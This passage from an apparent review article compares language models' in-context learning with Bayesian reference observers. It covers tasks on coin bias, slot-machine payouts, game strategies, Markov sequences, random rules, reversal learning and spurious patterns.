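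The result on model size also conflicts with the coin experiments, even within one family of models. Pythia's coherence rose from 0.51 in its small version to 0.68 in its 12-billion-parameter version, while its coin predictions did not improve. Larger models contain more information about what Austen's readers like, which helps with the coherence test but not with counting heads in a series of coin flips.

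Earlier work raised the possibility that models learn more from good news than from bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose between pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos, 96 times in each run. They then fitted its choices with the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the payout the model expects from a machine, r is the payout it gets, and α is the learning rate. With a constant rate, this is again a fading memory, with a discount factor of 1 − α. The fitted rate was 0.87 when a machine did better than expected and 0.10 when it did worse. An agent with these rates would come to value a machine that pays half the time as if it paid about 90 per cent of the time.

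When Claude also learned what the other machine would have paid, it gave more weight to bad news than to good news about the machine it had rejected. When the prompt said that someone else had played, it weighted good and bad news equally. The same three patterns appeared in small transformers that Schubert and colleagues trained purely to win as much as possible from such machines, so the asymmetry may be a good strategy for choosing. The inflated values still rank better machines above worse ones, but they would be poor probability estimates. The learning rates are also inferred from choices, and the researchers acknowledge that some other process could produce the same choices.

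### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the model reads | What counts as its belief | Main departure from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* | Flips listed in a sentence, with a change halfway | Probability of "heads" as the next word | Forgets old flips |
| Zhang and colleagues | Die rolls or numbers, with a change halfway | Probability of the next outcome | Forgets old observations |
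| Samanta and colleagues | Flips from a fixed coin, with running totals | Probability of answering A or B | Small models move too little, large ones too far |
| *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* | A remark by a speaker | Probabilities of names and sentences | Moves too little |
| Schubert and colleagues | Payouts from slot machines | Choices | Learns more from good news about its own choices |

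These experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Li and colleagues varied the format and the question within the same models, and they measured the weight of a belief in a way that separates the prior from the update. After a record of 64 flips, they added 16 new ones and compared how strongly the prediction depended on the share of heads in the old flips and in the new ones. From this they calculated how many new flips the old record was worth. For a Bayesian observer of a coin with a constant bias, the old record is worth 64 new flips however strong the prior is, because a strong prior weakens the influence of old and new flips equally.

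In Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions, the record had the weight of 17 flips, hardly more than a record of 32 flips had. In Qwen3-8B's, records of any length had the weight of only 3 to 7 flips. A prior cannot make the weight stop growing as the record gets longer, so this is good evidence that the error is in these small models' updates, at least when we read them from the next token. The forgetting model also predicts that the weight stops growing, but it would need a constant factor of about 0.96 to give the record the weight of 17 flips, and the factor fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama in the earlier experiment was 0.47.

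Layout probably explains part of that gap. Li and colleagues repeated the earlier design, listing 100 flips in a sentence with a change halfway. In all three small models they tested, the last fifty flips had far more influence than the first fifty. When they wrote the record as a line of outcomes and added sixteen new flips to the same line, Llama's next-token prediction did not respond to the new flips at all. It did respond when the new flips started on a new line. With a bare string of 0s and 1s, it responded in both layouts. So the same model can neglect either the oldest or the newest flips depending on the layout, and no single discount factor describes that.

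The same update can look accurate or exaggerated depending on the readout. Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probability of heads rose by 1.38 points for every one-point increase in the record's share of heads, which is too much, but its stated estimate was nearly right. The readout also helps explain why stated biases had so little effect in the first experiment, since a rate given in words barely affects Llama-3.1-8B's next-token prediction.

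The wording of a question about the coin can change the result, although an ideal observer would answer from the same belief however the question was asked. In one test, Qwen3-32B read a summary of the counts from 64 flips. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the model gave the summary too much weight, treating it as equal to 128 new flips. When they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the summary too little weight, equal to only 42 new flips.

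The fitting method can also produce a false prior. Psychologists sometimes estimate a person's prior with a chain of questions. For example, they report seven heads in ten flips and ask how many heads to expect in 100. They then simulate ten flips of a coin that lands heads at the predicted rate, report the result and ask again. If each answer is a random draw from the person's posterior, the distribution of answers eventually matches the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this method to a language model, and the answers clustered at 0 and 100 heads, as if the model's prior were that every coin always landed on the same side.

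Cui and Yu (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose a model always repeats the observed frequency, answering 70 after seven heads in ten. The simulated flips then vary by chance until a round comes up all heads or all tails, and the chain can never leave that point. A chain that starts from three heads in ten will end at all heads 30 per cent of the time, whatever the model believes about coins. Starting the chain from different points reveals the problem, since a real prior should give the same final distribution each time.

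When Cui and Yu ran this check, the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, depended on the starting point almost exactly as they would if the model were just repeating the frequency it saw. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku centred on a fair coin regardless of the starting point. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads nearly every time, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so the chains could get stuck only at the other end. Taken at face value, this result would mean that GPT-4o expects every coin to land heads.

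Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but greater size alone does not seem to correct the weighting. Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and found that their stated estimates weighted a record of 64 flips like 20 to 53 new flips, and a summary of the same flips like 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Among current commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its result may come from counting the flips first, and it is unclear from the other two models' replies whether they did the same.

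## Repeating and history-dependent sequences: does more evidence reveal the rule?

Counting heads is enough to learn a coin's bias, but it can miss a rule that depends on the order of the flips. If the rule is short and has no exceptions, an ideal observer needs only a short part of the sequence to find it.

### From random-looking flips to repetition

Bigelow and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3.5 lists of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as head, tail, tail. The prompt said the flips might come from a fair coin or a non-random algorithm. After a short list, the models continued with irregular-looking flips. After a longer one, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct switched to repeating the pattern almost without exception. An older version, text-davinci-003, changed more gradually on longer patterns and did not become nearly certain. When the researchers asked directly whether a list was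 random, GPT-3.5 switched abruptly from a confident yes to a confident no, at a list length that varied with the pattern.

Some of this abruptness comes from how the researchers measured it. They added up the probabilities of the six-flip continuations that fitted the pattern, 3 of the 64 possible. For the observer who gives the repeating machine a prior of 1/1000, this total rises from 0.10 after six matching symbols to 0.37 after nine and 0.81 after twelve. Over the same stretch, the observer's probability for the next symbol alone rises only from 0.53 to 0.90.

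The timing of the switch is harder to judge. A Bayesian observer who prefers simple patterns would also switch later for more complicated ones. If the observer halves a pattern's prior for every extra bit needed to describe it, each extra bit delays the switch by one symbol, because each matching symbol doubles the odds. Nobody knows GPT-3.5's priors for such patterns, so the experiment shows that it could find short loops but not whether it found them at the right moment.

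### Naming the players of a game

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this uncertainty by listing every possible rule in the prompt. They simulated games of rock-paper-scissors between two players and asked models to name each player's strategy from a list of nineteen. Sixteen strategies choose each move with fixed probabilities regardless of earlier moves, for example rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The other three react to the opponent's previous move. One copies it, one plays the move that would have beaten it, and one plays the move that would have lost to it. At most one player in each game used a reactive strategy.

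The models read 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds. The researchers tested seven configurations: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode on and off. On average, all seven identified reactive players less often than other players, although for GPT-5 the difference could have been due to chance.

When histories grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, accuracy on players with fixed probabilities fell in all seven configurations, and accuracy on reactive players fell in nearly all. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 87 to 66 per cent on fixed-probability players and from 70 to 42 per cent on reactive players. GPT-5-mini's dropped from 72 to 30 per cent and from 58 to 40 per cent, respectively. Setting the rounds out in a table raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

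An ideal observer's accuracy cannot fall, on average, as evidence accumulates. For comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the likelihood of the history under each candidate strategy and picks the strategy with the highest likelihood. Bayes' rule leads to the same choice if all candidates are equally probable beforehand. The program identified every player's strategy correctly at every history length.

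Reactive players should be easy to identify. A player who chose moves evenly at random would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of copying the opponent's previous move ten times in a row. The perfect score on the other players after 100 rounds is more surprising. One candidate chooses rock, paper and scissors 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time, and another chooses them 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the time. If each move were an independent draw, the program should mistake the first player for the second, or for the version of the second with paper and scissors swapped, in about a fifth of 100-round games. The simulated games may therefore have matched their target frequencies unusually closely. By 1,000 rounds such mistakes should almost disappear, yet the language models were less accurate than at 100.

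### The right frequencies from the wrong rule

In a second experiment, four of the configurations read 1,000 rounds of a game with one reactive player, named both players, and then simulated 1,000 more rounds. A model's mistakes in the simulation could lead to further mistakes, so the researchers also ran a version in which the model always saw the true history and predicted only the next move. A reactive player's rule determines that move exactly, so a perfect score is possible. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

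| Model | Named both players correctly | Next move correct, all games | Next move correct, if it had named the player correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 18% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 78% | 93.3% | 97.2% |

The first column is a stricter test than the second because it also requires naming the non-reactive opponent. The errors in the last column are harder to excuse, because with reasoning off, DeepSeek could name a rule as simple as "copy the opponent's last move" and still get the next move wrong a third of the time.

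In the simulated games, a wrong rule can go unnoticed because the overall frequencies of rock, paper and scissors may be nearly right. The models misidentified 282 strategies. In 41.8 per cent of these cases, the frequencies were within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the correct ones, and in 62.1 per cent they were within 0.10. For example, a player who copies her opponent will play rock half the time if her opponent does, and anyone who looks only at the totals will think she favours rock. Rule-following changed little over the thousand simulated rounds, so most failures seem to come from starting with the wrong rule rather than gradually losing the right one.

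### Rules that reach further back

All these reactive rules depend on a single earlier round. Wang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek, with reasoning on, rules that depend on two earlier rounds, such as playing the move the opponent did not use in either of the last two rounds. The model still usually identified the player, but it less often followed the rule exactly. Rules that depended on both players' moves in one earlier round caused no such drop.

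To test longer dependence, the researchers replaced the game with a string of As, Bs and Cs in which the probabilities for each letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. Models read up to 2,048 letters and wrote a continuation. When the rule depended on one to four letters, the continuations usually fitted it better than overall letter frequencies alone would explain. When it depended on eight, most models' continuations no longer did.

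This decline is partly due to a lack of evidence, because the number of contexts (possible runs of preceding letters) triples with each additional preceding letter the rule depends on.

| Letters the rule depends on | Possible contexts | Average appearances of each context in 2,048 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 683 |
| 2 | 9 | 228 |
| 4 | 81 | 25 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.3 |

With eight letters, most contexts never appear, so even an ideal observer could not learn what follows them or recover the complete rule. Wang and colleagues answer that the string still contains useful information. At eight letters, an n-gram program that used shorter contexts when it had not seen the full one came closer to the true probabilities than any of the language models did. The models therefore missed information that simple counting could find.

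Including the rule and its probabilities in the prompt did not reliably help either. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have trouble applying the rule as well as inferring it. But a complete table for eight letters has 6,561 rows, and finding the right row for every new letter is itself difficult. The test also requires the model to produce random letters in the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee found that instruction-tuned models do this badly even when they can describe the proportions correctly, so some of the error may be unrelated to sequences.

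### Small models that predict almost optimally

Much smaller models did well in a test that required only prediction. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave open Qwen and Llama models strings from 234 hidden Markov models and read the token probabilities for the next symbol. As the strings grew from 4 to 2,048 symbols, the language models' accuracy generally rose, and in many settings it came close to that of an algorithm given each process's true probabilities. The language models usually learned faster than Baum–Welch, a standard algorithm for estimating a hidden Markov model from data.

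The models did best when the process was fairly predictable and the influence of its past faded quickly. How quickly it fades depends on a number called λ₂, the factor by which the influence of the present hidden state shrinks at each step. For the dealer who swaps coins one time in ten, λ₂ is 0.8. When λ₂ is 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the influence remains after seven steps, but when it is 0.99, the same decline takes about 460 steps. In slow or very random processes, the models approached the reference late or not at all. These processes are harder for any predictor, and the models also had to learn probabilities that the reference was given, so the gap doesn't show that they used the evidence badly.

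The successes don't show that the models tracked the hidden state, because Dai and colleagues found that when the influence of the past fades quickly, a predictor with the true probabilities but only the recent symbols can do almost as well as one that uses the whole sequence. A follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compared twelve open models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) with several known algorithms on 75 processes. The models' predictions again approached the exact Bayesian ones as the strings got longer, but no single algorithm matched the models in every setting.

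Three kinds of algorithm came close. Two predict from a fixed window of recent symbols. The third, spectral learning, counts single symbols, pairs and triples, and uses the counts to build a belief that it updates with every new symbol. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it was much better than the language models on short strings. They also trained a small transformer on a single process, and it attended mostly to a few recent symbols. Balcells, Lee and colleagues had similarly found that general models encode beliefs about the hidden state but predict about as accurately as if they saw only the last few symbols.

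The 2025 study also tested predictions of real animals' choices. Seven mice had to turn a wheel towards a pattern on a screen. Given records of more than 1,000 trials, a language model predicted the mice's choices with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 82.2 per cent for a model designed by neuroscientists. In a second task, rats had to learn which side was more likely to give a reward as the probabilities gradually changed. Longer records barely improved the language model's predictions of the rats' choices, and a specialised model did much better.

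### Rules drawn at random

A language model may do well on a sequence because it has seen many like it in training. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) reduces this advantage by drawing rules at random. Each rule is a machine with three states. It reads the letters a, b and c, moves from state to state in a fixed way, and outputs 0 or 1 after each letter. For example, one machine outputs 1 whenever it has read an even number of a's.

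In one task, models saw 30 letters, each followed by an output except the last, and had to supply the missing output. As a reference, the researchers tried every possible three-state machine, discarded those that contradicted the outputs shown, and took a vote among the predictions of the rest. This amounts to Bayes' rule with equal priors, since each remaining machine has a likelihood of 1.

| Method | Correct outputs |
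|---|---|
| Vote of all machines that fit | 96.4% |
| Counting what followed the last five characters | 93.5% |
| Counting what followed the last three characters | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the best language model | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% |
| Always choosing the commoner output | 68.9% |

All the language models did worse than counting with three characters. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on sequences from similar machines beat such counting, so the architecture can do better.

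The prompts used for these scores did not specify what kind of rule produced the string. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it was a three-state machine and asked it to reason, its accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent, as good as the vote of all machines. With reasoning but without this information, its accuracy was 83.6 per cent. GPT-5 could therefore use the evidence well once the prompt gave it the hypothesis space. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini also improved, from 74.7 to 86.1 per cent, and to 92.4 per cent when the prompt described the machine as a house with rooms and portals. GPT-4o did not improve.

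The information was less useful in a harder task, in which models saw 30 complete strings that a machine accepted and had to finish another. The strings had no intermediate outputs to show the machine's state directly. GPT-5 scored 77.9 per cent without any description, 87.5 per cent with the house story and 66.0 per cent with the direct description. The vote of all machines was right essentially every time.

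### Every short program as a hypothesis

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a far larger hypothesis space. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language whose programs flip bits on a tape. They gave shorter programs higher prior probabilities and ruled out programs that contradicted any example. The models saw up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to give its output for another input.

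The reference was right 98 per cent of the time after four examples and always after five. The language models averaged 62 per cent after eight, and the best reached 92 per cent. The choice of prior is unlikely to explain this shortfall, because after eight examples all the remaining programs gave the same answer in 93 per cent of cases. A longer program outside the list could give a different answer, but only a learner with an unusual preference for complicated programs would choose it.

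The wrong answers look more like copying than like inference with an unusual prior. Overall, 41 per cent of them exactly repeated an output shown in the prompt, and 70 per cent did so after eight examples. Only 2.8 per cent matched the most probable answer under the reference.

As examples accumulated, the models' answers went from wrong to right 13,702 times, but also from right to wrong 6,545 times. In 24 per cent of the cases that a model solved at some point, its final answer was wrong. The reference's answers went from wrong to right 406 times and from right to wrong only 46 times. Those 46 changes all came at the first or second example, and the reference always recovered.

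An ideal observer can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing more evidence. Suppose three programs remain, with posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first two would output 1 and the third 0, so the observer answers 1. If the next example rules out the second program, the remaining probabilities become 0.43 and 0.57, and the observer's answer changes to 0. If the first program is the true one, this new answer is wrong, even though that program's probability has risen. But once all the remaining programs give the same answer, further examples cannot change it. Some reversals are therefore reasonable, but it would be strange for a Bayesian observer to lose right answers this often.

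The result Ozelim and Zenil emphasise most is less convincing. They compared the models' full probabilities with those of the reference, and 45 of 46 models were further from it than choosing 0, 1 or "end" at random would be. This comparison does depend on the prior, and the prompts didn't describe the programming language or the preference for short programs.

The comparison also included a task in which models predicted a program's output symbol by symbol. In this task, 89 per cent of the mismatch concerned when the output would end. The researchers had selected outputs with at least three bits, so the reference often predicted endings that could not happen, and 39 of 80 model configurations predicted the actual symbols better than the reference did. When the researchers ignored endings, 69 of the 80 were still further from the reference than random typing, but the effect was only about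 a third as large. The models' predictions generally moved towards the reference late in the sequence, with the median mismatch falling from 0.59 bits after two symbols to 0.43 after eight.

### Noise or a new rule?

So far the rule has stayed the same throughout each sequence. When the rule can change, an observer who sees a surprising outcome must decide whether it was bad luck or a sign of a new rule. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested this with a game in which a model chooses between two planets for 250 rounds, winning or losing 100 coins each time. Either one planet gives an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other 20 per cent, or both give 50 per cent. These odds change once the model has chosen the better planet in seven of its last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds at most. The researchers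 warned the model in the prompt that the better planet might change several times.

A single loss is weak evidence of a change. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that her planet is the good one, and gives the other two 5 per cent each. One loss lowers her confidence to 73 per cent, two in a row to 45 per cent and three in a row to 18 per cent. She should stay after one loss and switch after three. The people in the comparison group switched after about half of their losses, which may be too often, so switching less than they did is not necessarily a mistake.

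The researchers ran the game with two schedules. In the fixed one, the three conditions always came in the same order, and in the random one, the next condition was equally likely to be either of the other two.

| Model | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a change | Wins in 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
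| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |

People stayed with the old favourite for only 2.9 rounds on average. DeepSeek stayed for more than 16 rounds, the longest any condition can last, so it often missed a change completely. Choosing at random would win 125 rounds on average, more than DeepSeek won under either schedule and more than GPT-5.2 won under the fixed one. The game is hard for good players too, because the conditions change soon after they find the better planet.

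All three models clung to old favourites for longer under the random schedule, yet they won more. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that a good total can hide rigid behaviour. That is a fair warning, but the schedules may explain much of the difference. Under the fixed schedule, the favourite always changes from one uneven condition to the next. Under the random schedule, the same planet becomes the favourite again a quarter of the time, after a spell in which both planets pay equally. Staying with that planet is then the right choice, but the researchers' definition of clinging appears to count it as a mistake.

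They also fitted learning rates to the choices, as Schubert and colleagues had done for Claude v1.3. DeepSeek's rate under the fixed schedule was 0.42 after wins and 0.03 after losses, an even stronger bias toward learning from wins. Gemini's rates were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, but became 0.37 and 0.14 when the fitted rule also adjusted the value of the planet not chosen. Under both fitting rules, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 learned less from losses than from wins, and DeepSeek's rate after losses was close to zero.

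### What separates success from failure

In the hidden Markov experiments, predictions kept improving up to 2,048 symbols, but in rock-paper-scissors, identification got worse well before that, so length alone doesn't explain these results. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning needed few examples to reach a modest standard. Its errors continued to fall with more examples, but it fell behind established statistical methods when there were many.

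Randomness is not the main obstacle either. The three-state machines and the short programs involve no randomness, and models still fell well short of what could be inferred from the examples. Randomness does slow down every learner, so low accuracy on a very random process may be the best any learner could do.

How much history a prediction requires seems to matter more. Models came closest to the ideal when the last few symbols contained nearly all the useful information, as in a hidden Markov process where the influence of earlier symbols fades quickly. Induction heads and similar circuits can find what followed those symbols earlier in the prompt. On the three-state machines, the best language model was 8 percentage points below the ideal when it was given the intermediate outputs, and 17 points below without them, when it had to work out the state from whole strings.

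Naming a process also requires more than predicting it. To name a rock-paper-scissors player, a model must combine evidence from hundreds of rounds and compare nineteen candidates. To predict a reactive player's next move, it only needs to find an earlier round in which the opponent made the same move. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek without reasoning failed to predict reactive players' moves nearly half the time.

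The form of the question may explain the rest. Dai and colleagues gave models a bare string and read the next-token probabilities, which is close to the pretraining task. Wang and colleagues gave models instructions and a labelled list of rounds, then scored a written answer. Li and colleagues' coin experiments showed that such differences can change the result within a single model. Researchers could separate the causes by giving one model the same 1,000 rounds in both forms and comparing its token probabilities, written prediction and named strategy with the same exact posterior.

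## Missed rules and imagined rules

GPT-5 matched the exact reference on three-state machines once the prompt described the kind of rule to look for. Outside such experiments, nobody supplies that description, and the learner's hypothesis space may not include the true rule. Statisticians call such a space misspecified.

Bayes' rule can't show that all the available hypotheses are wrong, because it divides a total probability of 1 among them however badly they fit. Suppose an observer who considers only coins of fixed bias sees heads and tails alternate perfectly for 100 flips. She becomes nearly certain that the coin is close to fair and keeps giving heads a probability of about 0.5. Her average loss is the same as it would be for a fair coin. To notice her mistake, she has to check something her hypotheses take for granted, such as how often the outcome switches. It switched 99 times, while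 a fair coin would switch about 50 times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checks of this kind for automated research, because rescaling the probabilities of several poor models can hide the need for a new one.

An observer like this misses a real rule. Language models make this error and also the opposite one, seeing a rule in random data.

### A threshold or an interval?

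*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies missed rules with a small game. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, and each has a label of 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every input from some number upwards has label 1. Under an interval rule, only the inputs between two numbers have label 1, so the labels return to 0 at the top of the range. Each observation has an 8 per cent chance of showing the wrong label.

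The source is a plain threshold in 40 per cent of games and an interval in 25 per cent. In another 20 per cent it is a threshold with one or two exceptions, which are inputs whose label is permanently reversed. In the remaining 15 per cent the threshold moves during the game.

In one history, all sixteen observations fit a threshold at 4 except the two of input 15, which both had label 0. Input 16 has not appeared yet. The table compares the best-fitting version of each main explanation.

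| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood, relative to a perfect fit | Share of the total | Label it predicts for input 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 4, with two wrong observations | 0.0250 | 1/132 | 7% | 1 |
| Threshold at 4, with an exception at 15 | 0.0005 | 1 | 19% | 1 |
| Interval from 4 to 14 | 0.0021 | 1 | 74% | 0 |

The interval is more probable than the lone exception partly because there are only 120 possible intervals but 256 ways to combine a threshold with one exception, so each combination has a smaller prior. The interval is also more probable than noise because the odd label at 15 was repeated. After a single odd label there, the two would have been about equally probable. The exact posterior, which includes every version of every explanation, is 0.71 for an interval and 0.21 for a threshold with exceptions.

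### When a better rule is not worth its price

Considering more rules takes more computation, so Li and colleagues penalize it in their game. A player starts with a predictor that uses only threshold rules. The player's score for each future label is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gives it. The player can keep this predictor or, for a small penalty, "patch" it with a separate record for one odd input. For a larger penalty, the player can "expand" to a predictor that covers every kind of source in the game. The player can also take a penalty of 0.1 to see the next label before choosing.

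Let p be the probability that the richer predictor is needed, Δ the loss per round from lacking it when it is needed, and δ the loss per round from using it when it is not. With H rounds left and a price of c, expanding is better than never changing if

p > (c/H + δ) / (Δ + δ)

If Δ is 0.3, δ is 0.02 and the price is 4, a player with 30 rounds left should expand once p exceeds 0.48. With 15 rounds left, p must exceed 0.90. With 10 rounds left, the threshold is 1.31. Since p cannot exceed 1, even a player who is certain that the labels follow an interval should not expand.

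In the history above, with 30 rounds left, a patch price of 0.5 and an expansion price of 4, the best choice depends on which input comes next, even though the evidence is the same. If the next input is 16, the interval and the exception predict different labels, so the player should wait for the answer. If it is 2, they predict the same label, so waiting is worthless and the player should expand at once.

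A single input that is repeatedly odd is enough to make an interval more probable than an exception. But the price worth paying depends on how many other inputs the interval would predict correctly that a patch would not cover. With 20 rounds left and an uninformative next input, two odd inputs at the top of the range justify a price of up to about 4.5, and five justify up to about 11.7.

Small transformers learned to make this decision well from the score alone, without seeing the best actions. They lost less than 0.1 points per game compared with a near-optimal player. A program that expanded whenever the evidence passed a fixed level lost 1.19 points on average across prices and game lengths.

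### How far the predictions move

A language model that simply predicts the next label pays no price for considering intervals, so cost cannot excuse it for ignoring them. To measure whether models do ignore them, Li and colleagues built pairs of histories that are equally probable under every threshold. In one history, D, the odd labels are at the top of the range, where an interval explains them. In the other, D′, the same number of odd labels are in places that no interval fits. The researchers then asked about an input near the top that had not come up, and calculated

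κ = [logit q(D) − logit q(D′)] / [logit p(D) − logit p(D′)]

Here q is the probability the model gives to the label that the interval predicts, p is the probability the Bayesian reference gives to that label, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the reference gives 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second, while a model gives 0.6 and 0.5, κ is 0.15, which means the model has made 15 per cent of the ideal shift in log-odds.

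The researchers tested 14 versions of open models from the OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at various stages of training. The models read each history either by itself, after eight example games with thresholds, or after eight example games of all kinds. With three odd inputs, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43, while any Bayesian who gave intervals a prior of at least 0.005 would score above 0.80.

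A small prior for intervals only delays the response, as with the machine that repeats 001. A second odd input multiplies the odds of an interval over exceptions by about 16, so cutting the prior from 0.25 to 0.005 delays the response by only one or two inputs. A small transformer trained with intervals in 2 per cent of games behaved this way, with κ rising from 0.33 for one odd input to 0.95 for four. The language models produced 126 curves, one for each combination of model, context and way of writing the history. None matched the curve of a Bayesian with any prior for intervals.

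This is good evidence that a small prior for intervals is not the explanation, but weaker evidence against Bayesian updating in general, because the comparison varies only that prior. A Bayesian observer who considered many other kinds of rule, including some that only give neighbouring inputs similar labels, might also respond weakly.

### The missing step

How the response varies across inputs gives another clue. An interval that ends at 12 changes the predictions for 13 to 16 but not those for 5 or 6. The predictions of a Bayesian who considers intervals therefore show a step of about 1.1 in log-odds at the interval's upper end, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.75. An observer who knows only thresholds would suspect that the threshold had moved up, so her predictions would also change well below 12, with no step at 12.

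The language models' responses had no detectable step, and their predictions changed by 0.5 to 2.6 in log-odds at inputs well below the end. A change of 2.6 would lower the probability given to the correct answer from 92 to 46 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the old rule's failures but not to the rule that would explain those failures.

The change at the lower inputs is better evidence for this than the missing step, because the estimates of the step are imprecise. For the OLMo 3 base model, the 95 per cent interval for the step is −0.52 to 1.08, and its upper end is just below the reference's 1.12.

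It is also unclear whether the models were stretching a threshold. A pure threshold observer would have a κ of exactly zero, because she ignores whether the odd labels fit an interval. The models' values were small but positive. When the models had seen example games, their response weakened with distance from the odd inputs, as if they were copying the labels of nearby inputs. Without examples, their response was nearly the same everywhere, as if they had only revised how common each label was.

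Model size made little difference. When they read a history alone, six OLMo models with 32 billion parameters had κ values of 0.23 to 0.33 with three odd inputs. Qwen3-8B had the highest value of any model, 0.49.

### Predictions, decisions and reasoning

Li and colleagues also had 13 of the models play the full game, with the actions, prices and number of remaining rounds in the prompt. Among positions where the exact reference would expand, 53 to 65 per cent were ones where the models' predictions had moved towards the interval. Yet in ten models, "expand" was not the most probable action at any position in the whole set. In the other three, it was the most probable action about half the time, whether or not their predictions had moved.

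The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models' predictions contain a signal that the models do not use when making decisions. But the signal is crude, and decisions that followed the predictions would often be wrong. When the models read only a history, their predictions also moved towards an interval in 22 to 40 per cent of comparable games that actually had a threshold, compared with 2 per cent for the Bayesian reference.

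Listing the odd labels in the prompt did not help. Fully describing the four kinds of source made most models expand more often, but they did so equally often when the source was a plain threshold. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the probability of expanding on plain threshold games rose from 1.5 to 71 per cent.

The researchers then stated in the prompt how much expanding would gain per round. Eleven models expanded more when the gain was larger, but the price and the number of rounds left barely affected their choices. Three models that could write out their reasoning first, Qwen3-8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think, weighed the gain against the price and the remaining rounds in nearly the right proportions.

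Reasoning was much less useful when the models had to work out the gain from the history. Only Qwen3-8B finished reasoning within the length limit, typically after about 14,000 tokens. When the source was an interval, it gave expanding a probability of 8 per cent, while the reference expanded in 53 per cent of cases. In matching threshold games, the figures were 3.5 and 2 per cent. The words "interval" and "block" each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of Qwen's written solutions, so its reasoning seems to have hardly ever included the right kind of rule.

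But the prompt in that test said only that the full predictor could handle patterns "that a single boundary cannot express". The researchers gave the full description of the sources only to models that answered without reasoning, so it is unknown whether combining the description with reasoning would help here, as it did for GPT-5.

### Patterns in random numbers

In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find, and counted this among the "idols of the tribe", or *idola tribus*. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in five language models. They showed the models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence.

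Some series were regular, with a constant difference, a constant ratio, or differences that grew by a constant amount. Others were regular except for one term that was off by 1. The rest were random, and in half of those each number was larger than the one before. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each description was correct. In a trial, its judgments of whether a description was acceptable matched the researchers' for 20 of 21 descriptions.

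All five models described every constant-difference series correctly. The table gives their error rates on two harder kinds of series, first with the original prompt and then with a version that also allowed the answer "random" if the model found no significant regularity.

| Model | Random series: original prompt | Random series: "random" allowed | Constant difference with one term off: original prompt | Constant difference with one term off: "random" allowed |
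|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% | 84% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% | 79% | 75% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 48% | 6% | 48% | 33% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 57% | 3% | 43% | 17% |
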